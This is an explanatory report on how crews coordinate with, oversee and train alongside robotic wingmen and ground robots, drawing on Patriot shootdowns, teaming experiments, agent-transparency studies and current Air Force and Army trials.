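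Patriot also differs from robotic aircraft and vehicles because it stays still during an engagement, so it can't collide with its crew or stray from its position. Its software followed rules written by engineers, and the batteries behaved as designed when they fired at the false track. A learned agent may follow rules that nobody can state. However, current CCAs attack only targets that a person has selected, while Patriot in automatic mode could fire without that selection. The shootdowns are strong evidence that trained crews can lose track of what an automated system is about to do, but they can't be used to estimate an accident rate for CCAs.

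Hayhurst and colleagues, who apply the Patriot case to robotic wingmen, point out that the Army still rates the readiness of Patriot units by their maintenance and equipment. A battery with working launchers could be rated ready even if its crew misunderstood automatic mode. An air force that counted only how many CCAs were fit to fly would also fail to detect whether crews misunderstood them.

### Flying a drone with a software crewmate

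In Arizona State University experiments on everyday coordination, three crew members fly one simulated drone and photograph targets. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot the height and speed limits for the next target. The pilot and the photographer agree on settings that suit the camera, and the photographer then tells the others whether the picture is good. Each has information the others lack, so they have to share it by text chat before the drone passes the target.

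Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, first tested whether people treat a teammate differently when they believe it is software. Every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the teams that theirs was software. People who believed this gave the pilot more suggestions. In the later missions, they also reported less workload and liked working with the pilot more. Directing a machine closely is therefore not always a sign of distrust, though an observer who counted only the suggestions might have concluded that these people trusted the pilot too little.

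The main experiment used a real software pilot, built on a model of human thinking called ACT-R, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Thirty teams each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In some teams the pilot was the software, in some a person as new to the task as the other two members, and in the rest an experimenter who knew when to ask for information and when to pass it on. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) later compared the three kinds of team.

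| Average | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The software teams' overall score did not differ significantly from the novices'. But the software teams were slower to get a good picture at each target, the part of the task that depends most on sharing information in time. Their scores also fell between the first mission and the last, while teams with the expert improved.

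In 120 earlier test runs with simple programs as its crewmates, the software averaged 889, well above the novice pilots. With people, it averaged 608. Part of the drop came from malfunctions. In four missions the software stopped responding to its crewmates, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. The rest of the drop suggests that testing an agent with other programs can badly overstate how well it will do with a human crew.

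In Cooke and colleagues' study, the software teams offered fewer status updates than the novices, but they also asked fewer questions about each other's status, averaging 5.5 in the first mission against the novices' 14.2. By the last mission the novices' average had roughly halved to 7.4, probably because crewmates had learned what each would need and sent it without waiting to be asked. The software teams' average had barely changed, at 5.8. Cooke and colleagues concluded that the software teams did more "pulling" of information, by asking for it, than "pushing", by offering it unprompted. Their averages support only the narrower claim that these teams shared less information from the start and never learned to anticipate each other's needs.

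The software's limited English explains some of this. The researchers gave people a template for writing to it, which must have discouraged casual messages. Current language models wouldn't need the template, but they might still fail to predict that the photographer will want the new altitude in 20 seconds, because that requires keeping track of the crew's task as well as understanding its messages.

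Arizona State researchers later caused failures deliberately. In each of 22 teams, an experimenter played a software pilot that the two participants believed was an AI. Some failures blanked part of a crew member's screen, so someone else had to supply the missing figures. In others, the pilot repeatedly asked the same question, left a target before the photographer had finished, or set the altitude for the wrong target. To recover, a participant had to notice the odd behaviour and send the pilot the right information or direct it back to the target.

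The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by performance. The best group normally sent 1.2 unprompted messages a minute, which rose to 1.6 when a screen failed and 2.0 when the pilot failed. The weakest group normally sent 0.9, which rose to 1.4 for a screen failure and 1.5 for a pilot failure, so it reacted to both in much the same way. The best teams also asked more questions when the pilot failed but did not send more chat messages overall, which suggests that what people said mattered more than how much they typed. But part of this pattern was bound to appear, because the researchers used the number of failures each team overcame to sort the groups, and teams overcame failures by exchanging information.

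*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that covers this research, finds that mixed teams score lower than all-human ones on coordinated awareness of a situation and have trouble reorganising when something new happens. It links the lower scores to software that doesn't anticipate its crewmates' needs. The experiments apply better to a control vehicle, where several soldiers share the work around each robot, than to a single-seat fighter. A pilot alone with a failing CCA has no crewmate in the photographer's role to notice that it has left a target too soon.

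### Collisions and crashes

The Marine Corps' first coordination problem is keeping drones from colliding with crewed aircraft. In 2025 Col. Derek Brannon, who directs a planning group for Marine aviation, said that the service still had a lot to learn about flying a drone beside an F-35 and "not hitting each other", according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*. If a drone 150 metres to the side of a fighter is heading 30 degrees toward it at 500 knots, the two could collide in just over a second, which leaves almost no time for an override.

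In the X-62A's dogfights with a crewed F-16, the aircraft came close at high speed without an accident. But TWZ pointed out that the two jets were exchanging data the whole time. The agent didn't have to find the F-16 with its own sensors, so the flights were a poor test of what happens when the link fails in the middle of a turn. Existing systems that detect and avoid other aircraft don't solve this problem, because developers have designed them largely for controlled airspace, where traffic is much more orderly than in a fight.

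In 2026, CCAs flew in formation with crewed fighters and with each other, which has eased the worry somewhat. But a planned formation is easier to coordinate than one that breaks up under fire, when the fighter's pilot and several agents all need new airspace at once. The Marines are moving slowly. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that their wingman drone will start operational testing in about 2029, and quoted an official who planned to "start out small, work our way up".

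The CCA crash with the clearest published explanation, the loss of a YFQ-42A in April 2026, was caused by an autopilot error rather than a failure of teaming. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) reports that the Air Force and the company investigated together and that their findings led to a software change. The published cause involves no misread order, lost link or conflict over airspace, and the same error could have destroyed the aircraft on a solo flight.

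Pilots who hear about the crash should therefore be more cautious about the YFQ-42A's autopilot, at least until the fix has been shown to work, but the crash gives them little reason to change their view of how CCAs behave in a team. There is no published finding so far that poor coordination with its crew caused the loss of a CCA. This is only weakly reassuring, because fighter pilots have directed these aircraft in the air on very few flights, none of them in combat.

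## Showing the crew what the machine intends

A crew can coordinate with a machine more easily if it knows what the machine will do next. For example, if the cockpit display shows that a pilot's collaborative combat aircraft is about to switch from patrolling to escorting another aircraft, the pilot can keep the patrol area covered. Designers can show the machine's plan on a display, make the machine move in ways that reveal its plan, or rule out some actions so that the crew never has to anticipate them. Displays take up the crew's attention, revealing movements may also inform the enemy, and ruling out actions makes the machine less flexible.

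### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

*Transparency* is how far an interface shows what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a three-level model of this for the US Army. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and constraints. Level 3 adds its predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty.

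In Search's example, a pilot orders a CCA to patrol a square area, and one corner then becomes unavailable. The display might show the following (details invented for illustration).

| Level | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|
| 1. What it is doing | Patrolling. Will turn left in 10 seconds and cut across the area (dashed line on the map) |
| 2. Why | North-east corner closed. Cutting across covers more ground than following the new edge |
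| 3. What it expects | Back at the edge in two minutes. Should cover 85 to 95 percent of the open area. Unknown how long the corner will stay closed |

The first row is enough to keep the turn from surprising the pilot. The reason in the next row also lets the pilot correct the agent's information. If the pilot knows that the corner has reopened, telling the agent will fix this turn and later ones, whereas an override fixes only this one. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) similarly argues that people who can see an agent planning around an unimportant constraint can tell it to ignore that constraint. The prediction in the last row helps the pilot decide whether the result is acceptable, even if the pilot doesn't follow the reasoning.

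Chen and colleagues thought that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result, rather than all three levels. They also thought that transparency should lower trust when the display reveals an unreliable agent's weaknesses.

Good design can help crews take in the information faster. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, a proposed route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid once the operator confirms it. Another design gives the largest icons to the vehicles that can arrive soonest and uses opacity to show how well each vehicle suits the task. A pilot could then see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest aircraft.

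Reasons are hardest to show for a learned agent. If an agent follows rules, the display can show the rule it applied. A learned policy contains only connection strengths, so engineers need another program to turn its choice into a reason. That program might produce a plausible but false reason, and the pilot would then base a mental model of the agent on it. The planned action can also be hard to show, because a policy that chooses one control movement at a time may have no route to draw. Engineers could run the policy ahead in a simulator to predict its path, but the prediction would be only as accurate as the simulator.

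### Whether more information helps

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. Students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a plan and a backup for each mission. Each student did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made the agent's first choice wrong.

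The results come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. The percentages for the basic display and the last column are derived from its figures.

| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choices out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
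| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

People with the basic display did little better than someone who accepted every recommendation, who would have made five right choices. Seeing the reasons helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The uncertainty information helped mainly with rejecting bad advice, which matters more if a mistake could kill someone. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose, with no increase in workload or response time.

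These conditions favoured the display, though. Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the agent's advice was always accurate, even when the advice was wrong. The errors also came from things the agent hadn't taken into account, so people could catch them by comparing its reasons with their own messages. A display would help less if a sensor fault had corrupted both the agent's choice and the reasons on the screen.

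Later experiments have mostly found that giving reasons helps. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions with a recommender that was right 75 percent of the time. With the more transparent display, they decided faster and more accurately and reported less workload. They had up to 25 seconds for each decision and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

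But an explanation can make bad advice more persuasive. The same paper describes two earlier experiments in which transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad, mostly because they accepted more of the good advice, but also made them more inclined to agree in general. In another experiment, people with more information rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling it from good advice. Some people apparently assume that advice is sound because it comes with reasons, without checking them.

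Adding detail to a machine's explanation can cancel the benefit of giving one. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which people guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people chose better routes and were less likely to accept bad suggestions unthinkingly than when it gave none. When it also gave the age of the report, such as one hour, people did about as badly as those who got no reason, yet they reported more trust than those who got only the reason. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened since. In a second experiment, where people could see information about both routes, the effect of the reasons depended on how prone people were to complacency.

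*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest warning that showing aircrew more about their automation can make their work harder. Twenty-four qualified US Army aviators did several tasks at once on a computer, with automation that could take over some of the work. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons raised the aviators' workload and lowered their understanding of the situation. They did best with a plain display and automation that took over only when they agreed to it. Vogl and colleagues recommend making plain displays the default and showing more only in certain phases of a flight or on request.

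This result may differ from Mercado and colleagues' because the participants had different tasks. The students' main job was to judge the agent's plan, so reading about the plan was part of the work. The aviators had to look away from other tasks to read the extra information, as a fighter pilot would. That can't be the whole explanation, because RoboLeader's reasons didn't add to the workload of people who were also doing several tasks. However, those reasons were only a few words long.

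Showing details on request may save attention, but it doesn't seem to improve decisions. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), operators were no more accurate when they could choose how much to see than when the setting was fixed. An overloaded pilot may also be too busy to ask for the detail that would reveal a problem. Automatic reminders may not solve this either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people whose trust was inappropriate got a message to take their time and check the display carefully, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The attention aid that pilots tried in live flight did better, perhaps because it helped them decide where to look.

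A meta-analysis by Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and found no conclusive evidence that transparency improves performance on average. "Transparency" covers everything from a dashed line to a paragraph of text, so this finding doesn't rule out a benefit from particular designs. For a fighter pilot already at risk of information overload, the results favour a display that always shows the next action and adds a short reason when the action is unusual.

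### Predictable and legible motion

A machine can also show its plan by the way it moves, which takes up no space on a screen. In 2013, robotics researchers led by Anca Dragan distinguished *predictable* motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. Both definitions assume that people expect others to act efficiently, so an observer treats a small detour as a clue to the goal.

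Suppose two robotic vehicles, A and B, are driving toward a fork 200 metres ahead, and both will go left. Their agents chose the route, so the crew in the control vehicle behind them thinks left and right are equally likely. Vehicle A takes the most direct path, down the middle of the track until it reaches the fork. Vehicle B moves to the left side of the track straight away. From experience, the crew believes that vehicles going left do this in 20 of 100 runs and vehicles going right in only 2. The chance that B is going left is therefore:

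20 / (20 + 2) = 91 percent

Vehicles stay in the middle equally often whichever way they will go at the fork, so the crew can't tell from A's path which way it will go until it turns. At 20 miles per hour the fork is 22 seconds away, and the crew gets most of that time as extra warning about B.

If the crew had ordered both vehicles to go left, A's path would be better, because the crew would learn nothing from B's early move and might mistake it for a steering fault. So legible motion is useful mainly when the agent has chosen the goal, and predictable motion is useful mainly when the crew has chosen it.

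Exaggeration stops working after a point. If B drove up onto the verge, the crew might wonder whether it was avoiding a mine. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. In tests with novices, exaggeration within the limit made the motion more legible, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort when a person and a robot did a physical task together.

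In combat, an enemy can read the same clue. A gunner watching the fork could aim at the left branch before B gets there. A line on the crew's map could give the same warning about A without A changing its path, and the enemy wouldn't see the line unless it had broken into the link. Dragan showed that the mathematics of legible motion also applies to deception. A vehicle could drift right to mislead the gunner and then turn left, but this would also mislead its own crew if the link failed before the true plan reached the map.

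Legible motion therefore makes most sense where people are close and the enemy isn't watching, such as when a robot drives among soldiers on foot or a CCA joins a fighter's formation. It doesn't help a pilot whose CCA is out of sight 40 miles away.

### Hard limits on behaviour

A hard limit is a rule that the agent can't break, whatever it has learned. For example, a boundary keeps a vehicle inside an area, and a minimum separation keeps it at least a set distance from other vehicles. Designers can also reserve actions for people, most importantly releasing a weapon. A simpler program can enforce these limits by checking the agent's commands before they reach the controls and blocking or changing any that would break a rule.

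Limiting where a CCA can fly can rule out many surprises. At 500 knots, the aircraft covers about 31 kilometres in two minutes, so a pilot who looks away for that long might find it anywhere in a circle of roughly 3,000 square kilometres. A boundary 20 kilometres on each side confines it to 400 square kilometres, or 13 percent of that area. The pilot still can't tell where in the square it will be or why it turned, but can safely send another aircraft through the airspace outside and can see the boundary on a map at a glance.

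*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that limited trust may sometimes be enough. In its fictional mission with a ground robot, soldiers trust the machine "within defined bounds", provided it is reliable and people continue to oversee it. Such trust suits a learned agent well, because engineers can test a short rule far more thoroughly than a policy.

A limit also blocks unexpected actions that would help. A CCA confined to its square can't leave it to escape a missile. If only a person can release a weapon, a broken link leaves the CCA unable to attack, even when the target is genuine and the delay gets people killed. Designers could allow exceptions, such as crossing the boundary when the sensors detect a missile launch, but a false detection could then send the CCA out of the square when the pilot is counting on it to stay inside.

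Pilots need more separation from a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) when they can't predict its movements. If a CCA turns directly toward the fighter's path at 500 knots, the two must start about 1.3 kilometres apart for the pilot to have five seconds to react, which rules out close formation. The distance can be much shorter if software enforces the separation automatically, but the pilot then depends on the software and on accurate positions for both aircraft.

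Limits can also conflict. If a fighter flies toward a CCA in the corner of its square, the CCA may have to either leave the area or get too close to the fighter. On a narrow track, two robots that must stay 20 metres apart can't pass each other. Engineers have to decide in advance which limits take priority, and crews need to know that order, or the machine's behaviour will surprise them when limits conflict.

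### When a confidence score misleads

Another approach is to express the agent's uncertainty as a single number. A confidence score of 80 percent is accurate if advice with that score is right 80 times in 100. Engineers can check this in training, but the score may become inaccurate when conditions change.

Suppose a CCA gives 100 recommendations to attack, each with a confidence score of 80 percent. The crew gains one point for following a correct recommendation, loses two for following a wrong one, and gets none for ignoring one. In the field, the enemy uses better decoys than those used in training, so only half of the recommendations are right.

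| Invented case | Score shown | Right | Wrong | Points from following all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 80 | 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Field | 80% | 50 | 50 | 50 − 100 = −50 |

Following the advice helps only if more than two thirds of it is right. A pilot who learned in training to act on a score of 80 percent would do worse in the field than one who ignored the CCA, and the display would show the same score in both settings.

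Feedback could expose the problem fairly quickly. If the advice really were right 80 percent of the time, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of being right five or fewer times in ten. Participants in the F-16 simulator got feedback after every decision, but a pilot who fires at a distant contact and turns away may never learn whether it was a real target.

Even a reasonably accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. The 2024 experiment with 131 students also tested labels that told about half of them whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice and took longer to decide. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also describes an experiment by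 McGuirl and Sarter on ice building up on aircraft, in which a display of changing confidence made pilots less likely to accept bad advice, but many of them disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low. Always doing the opposite of low-confidence advice on a yes-or-no question leads to more wrong decisions than following it if the advice is still right 60 times in 100.

People also misread probabilities, especially very high and very low ones. A rise from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but it cuts errors from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics over bare numbers. They describe one experiment in which green, yellow and red marked how reliable each piece of information was, based on factors such as its age and the quality of the sensors. When the work was demanding, performance dropped less among people who had these colours than among people who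 didn't.

Colours like these show the pilot what might be wrong with the advice, which a single score does not. They still depend on the software detecting bad conditions, and it might miss an unfamiliar decoy. When the software detects a situation unlike any in its tests, removing the score from the display would be safer than continuing to show 80 percent.

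## How crews are trained for robotic partners

A display can show a pilot that a CCA is about to cut across its patrol area, but the pilot still has to know whether that is a good idea and what to do if it isn't. Pilots have to learn this in training, even though a software update may change how the aircraft behaves.

### What crews have to learn

Crews need to know where the agent fails in enough detail to predict its failures. For example, an instructor could pause a simulator just before a CCA chooses a turn, ask the pilot what it will do, and then resume the simulation. A pilot who correctly predicts 18 of 20 turns in rectangular patrol areas but only 9 of 20 in irregular ones (invented figures) learns to watch the agent more closely in irregular areas.

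Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers who work with opaque AI should think of themselves as its handlers, much like dog handlers, and should know how its developers trained it and what mistakes it has made. But a dog handler may work with the same dog for years, while an aircraft's AI agent can change during a flight. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter and CCA purchases, said at the AFA panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) that in February 2026 a test aircraft switched from Shield AI's agent to a second one mid-flight. A pilot flying beside that aircraft would have needed a different mental model for each part of the flight.

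Crews also have to learn to give orders the agent can use. A human wingman can guess what the leader would want if one corner of the patrol area closed, but a CCA may guess differently. Its pilot might learn to add "keep to the boundary" whenever other aircraft are likely to pass through. The operator of a ground robot might learn to send it to the ridge by the track instead of straight through tall grass. These habits add a few seconds to each order and can prevent a much longer correction.

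Teaching crews when to intervene is harder, because the answer depends on time and distance as well as on whether the action is a fault. A pilot could practise responding to the same odd turn at one mile and at 40 miles, until they are quick to override the first and query the second. Some surprises in training should also turn out well, because crews will learn to override every surprise if all the surprises in the simulator are faults. In the worked example of a new crew, only 27 percent of surprising actions were faults.

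An enemy will sometimes destroy the robotic partner or jam its link. The crew then has to do the machine's work themselves, using skills that may have faded. A pilot who has left part of the radar search to CCAs for six months may be slow at it alone, and a soldier whose robot usually drives itself may be clumsy at teleoperating it through a wood. Instructors could remove the machine without warning halfway through some exercises and schedule others with no machine at all. These exercises would leave less time for learning to command the machines. IDGA's *How CCA Will Transform Military Flight Training* expects the emphasis to move towards that skill and away from "stick-and-rudder" flying.

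After an update, crews have to find out which of the agent's habits have changed. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, told the panel that the dream is to criticise an agent's behaviour after a flight and receive the fix the next morning. Squadrons can't retrain from scratch every morning, but engineers could run the old and new software through, say, 200 standard situations. If the agent acts differently in eight of them, pilots can practise those eight before they fly, although this would miss any change outside the 200. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said "We're not there yet" when asked how the Air Force would train people to adapt to such changes.

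### Training people to share information or to expect mistakes

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested two kinds of training on the simulated drone Arizona State University uses for teamwork experiments. In each of 30 teams, two participants aged 18 to 33 worked as navigator and photographer, while an experimenter posed as a software pilot. The participants watched a half-hour slide show and completed a 40-minute practice mission, followed by five more 40-minute missions. The first of these went normally, and each of the other four had two failures.

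Ten teams received ordinary training. Ten received *coordination training*, in which the pilot set an example during the practice mission. It sent information sooner and waited 20 seconds instead of 60 before asking its crewmates for information they hadn't sent. The last ten received *calibration training*, which was meant to give them realistic expectations of the pilot. Their slides described it as "still in development" and prone to mistakes. In the practice mission, the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told the participants to send their messages again.

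Some failures affected the pilot and others the equipment, as in the university's other experiment with deliberate failures. One failure was a simulated cyberattack, in which the pilot headed for an enemy position while claiming to be on course. In another, a link stopped carrying the photographer's messages to the pilot.

| Compared with ordinary training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
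|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better | No clear difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Efficiency at each target | Better | No clear difference |
| Information offered per request made | More | No clear difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |

Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures, but neither did. Their explanation is roughly that people got better at what they had practised. Coordination training had encouraged teams to send the right information promptly, which could often get a confused pilot back on task. An equipment failure might require the photographer to send messages through the navigator, and no group had practised finding a new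 route like that.

In the group given calibration training, trust in the pilot stayed about level and ended higher than in the other two groups. But all the teams had seen the same kinds of failure, and the experiment did not measure how much trust the pilot deserved, so the training may have calibrated trust or may only have made people more forgiving. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence.

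Participants who judged more accurately when to trust the drone also had little chance to perform better, because only the pilot could steer it. Those who doubted the drone had to work with it anyway or give up. A fighter pilot can override a CCA or send a different one, so knowing when to trust it should matter more.

The coordination result is encouraging because small changes to 70 minutes of training still had an effect several missions later, but the effect may not last. *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, a related paper by Johnson, Demir and colleagues, found that teams with this training volunteered information more often, but that the advantage seemed to shrink over time. Crews might need refresher missions in which the agent again demonstrates good coordination.

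### Practice with varied problems

Teams handled equipment failures about equally badly after all three kinds of training, which suggests that teams should practise solving unfamiliar problems. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) recommends *perturbation training*, in which instructors disrupt the task during practice so that the team has to find new ways to coordinate. The paper describes simulators as well suited to this.

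*Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* (Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah, 2017) tested the method with 48 people, each paired with a robot. Each pair had to put out five house fires, with ten seconds at each step to agree which fire each partner would tackle. Thirty-six of the people worked entirely in simulation, where they practised for six rounds and then took three tests.

One group practised under the same conditions every time. The other two practised for two rounds in calm conditions, two in wind that spread the fires, and two in dry conditions that made houses burn out sooner. In one of the groups with varied practice, the robot kept a separate record of what it had learned in each condition. In the other two groups, the robot updated a single record, so later lessons could overwrite earlier ones.

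The people who had varied practice and the better robot did about as well as the repetition group in calm conditions. They did significantly better in one of two unfamiliar combinations of wind and dryness. In the other, they scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This is weaker evidence for varied practice than it looks, because the two groups also had different robots. A fairer comparison would be between the two groups whose robots used a single record, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues report no significance test for it. The two groups with varied practice differed only in their robots, and teams with the better robot did significantly better on two of the three tests. The researchers concluded that people could not make up for a robot's poor algorithm. An air force should therefore not rely on training to compensate for a poor agent.

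Another method is for the person and the machine to swap roles. *Human-robot cross-training* reports an experiment with 36 people in which this improved team performance more than standard ways of training the robot, and also affected how much people trusted it. A fighter pilot could try it by playing the CCA in a simulator, using only the data from its sensors and links. The pilot might discover that an order like "patrol over there", which is clear from the fighter, is ambiguous from the CCA. Swapping gets less practical as teams grow and roles become more specialised, so it would suit a pilot with one CCA better than a platoon with four robots.

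Johnson and colleagues recruited participants in and around a university, and so did Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Military crews should also improve at what they practise, but the size of the benefit may differ. They already have drilled habits of communication, so they may learn less from working with a well-behaved agent. Experience can even reverse a result. Showing people a machine's reasons helped students in one experiment and hindered Army aviators in another. Training also doesn't guarantee that crews will use what they learn. Brewer and colleagues reported that soldiers at Fort Carson were slow to adopt the robots' automation despite substantial training.

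These results are most useful for choosing which methods to try on real crews. No published experiment seems to have yet trained fighter pilots or armoured crews with the agents they will actually use and measured whether the training helped.

### How the Air Force is learning to use CCAs

Nobody has years of experience with collaborative combat aircraft, so the Air Force has no veteran instructors to teach the first squadrons. The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is supposed to fill that gap by working out tactics while companies are still developing the aircraft. Jensen, an MQ-9 pilot, started the work with an F-35 pilot. They want the tactics to be ready when the first production aircraft arrive.

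In April 2026, the unit's airmen both flew and maintained the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. In June, the unit led the CCA experiments in a Pacific exercise, using Australia's MQ-28 on the small island of Rota (Tran, 2026, *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*). In August, AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) described another recent exercise, in Nevada, where the YFQ-44A flew alongside crewed fighters.

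Jensen said the unit treats the agent much like a student pilot. The agent has to show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft before it gets harder tasks. Helfrich said that when human pilots first tried the control display, they wanted every piece of information and control over every small action. After seeing the agent perform "hundreds of times" in simulation, they asked to see less and gave broader orders.

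The pilots may have been calibrating their trust well. Three hundred simulated runs without a fault, for instance, would be fairly strong evidence that the agent fails less than once in 100 runs under those conditions. But Helfrich gave no figures for the agent's failures or the pilots' performance, so it is also possible that the pilots became complacent. They asked to see less especially during demanding tasks, which could partly reflect overload.

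When someone asked whether pilots needed a guidebook and a training syllabus for the tablet, Jensen replied that nobody needs a manual for a smartphone. That is a good aim for the tablet's controls, but pilots will still need to study how the agent behaves, which is why Search proposed an agent manual. A pilot can find the "patrol" button by trial and error, but shouldn't have to rely on trial and error to learn that the agent flies badly near the corner of its area.

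People other than the pilots who command CCAs will also need training. Jensen pointed out that in a strike with 150 aircraft, everyone has to trust the uncrewed ones to stay at their assigned altitudes. Dozens of people might also deal with one CCA in a day as control passes between them. The Air Force is still deciding what kinds of people its CCA squadrons need and whether to create a new speciality for them.

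In May 2026, the Air Force announced that it would move the training units for the F-35, F-16 and MQ-9 to Air Combat Command, according to IDGA. The Experimental Operations Unit belongs to the same command, so its new tactics may reach student pilots sooner.

Emerald Flag, in December 2026, is the first large exercise for the American CCAs. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in a practice attack on enemy air power, Trevithick and Altman reported. Bartlett described the CCAs' part as small but expected it to build "intangibles like trust". He thought those lessons would be as valuable as learning whether the radio and the "target" button worked.

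As of early December, the Air Force had not published any results from Emerald Flag. The exercise usually concentrates on networks and command systems, so it may reveal more about the data links than about the crews. For training, the most useful results would be how often pilots overrode a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, how often they were right to do so, and what surprised them.

### The Army's three-week course

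The Army began the first trial run of its Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course at Fort Benning on 10 February 2026, according to *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026). The Army planned three runs in the fiscal year that ended in September. The course is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants, preferably those about to join units that may have robots.

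In the first week, students learn about types of autonomy and about ground robots. They then plan an operation as a company commander while an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to the plan. The second week covers small drones, radio frequencies, and the effects of terrain and weather. It ends with a defensive exercise in which the students command an armoured company with robots attached. The third week covers leadership and ethics and ends with an attack exercise.

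The course covers some of the problems that armoured crews met in trials. A commander who understands how a wood blocks a radio link is less likely to send a robot behind one. But it trains people who plan for robots, so a graduate may know that a robot's software works poorly in tall grass while the operator in the control vehicle has never practised taking over when the robot stops there. Three weeks is also little time to cover ground robots, drones, radio and ethics in any depth. Murnin wrote at the start of the course's first run and so gives no results.

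### Debriefing a machine that can't explain itself

Pilots do much of their learning in the debrief after they land. Jensen described how a debriefer looks a wingman in the eye, asks why they did something, and keeps asking until the group finds an error of perception, decision or execution. An agent can't take part in this way, but the crew can use its records to answer some of the same questions.

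Suppose a CCA left its patrol at 14:07 and turned south. The crew can check its perception by comparing its sensor data with what other aircraft recorded. If only the CCA detected a missile launch, its sensor may have been wrong. Engineers can check the decision by replaying the flight data through the same software with the launch removed. If the agent now stays on patrol, the reported launch caused the turn, and if it still leaves, they have to look for another cause. They can check the execution by comparing the turn the agent commanded with the one the aircraft flew.

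The crew can then decide what needs to change. If the sensor reported a launch that didn't happen, the sensor is probably at fault. If the launch was real but the CCA responded poorly, the problem is probably in the agent. If the pilot forgot that their order allowed the CCA to leave, the pilot needs the practice.

Such an investigation can take engineers a long time. In early demonstrations they searched through code during the debrief, and Jensen said squadrons couldn't work like that. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory has therefore built ARCADE, an AI assistant for the Experimental Operations Unit. The laboratory says it analyses the mission plan and flight data and lets pilots question it as if the CCA's pilot "was sitting in the debrief room". ARCADE grew out of research led by Hosea Siu, who also led the Hanabi experiments, after a Reaper unit explained how much crews learn from debriefs. The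 laboratory delivered a prototype in early July, apparently of 2026.

ARCADE should save time, since pilots may ask dozens of questions about one mission. But it is a second AI system interpreting the records of the first, and it can make mistakes of its own. The laboratory acknowledges that bias and hallucinations, in which a language model makes something up, are obstacles to pilots' trust. It says it has made advances on both but gives no error rates. If a tool answered 95 percent of questions correctly and pilots asked 40, they would get two wrong answers on average, and there would be a 13 percent chance that all 40 answers would be correct.

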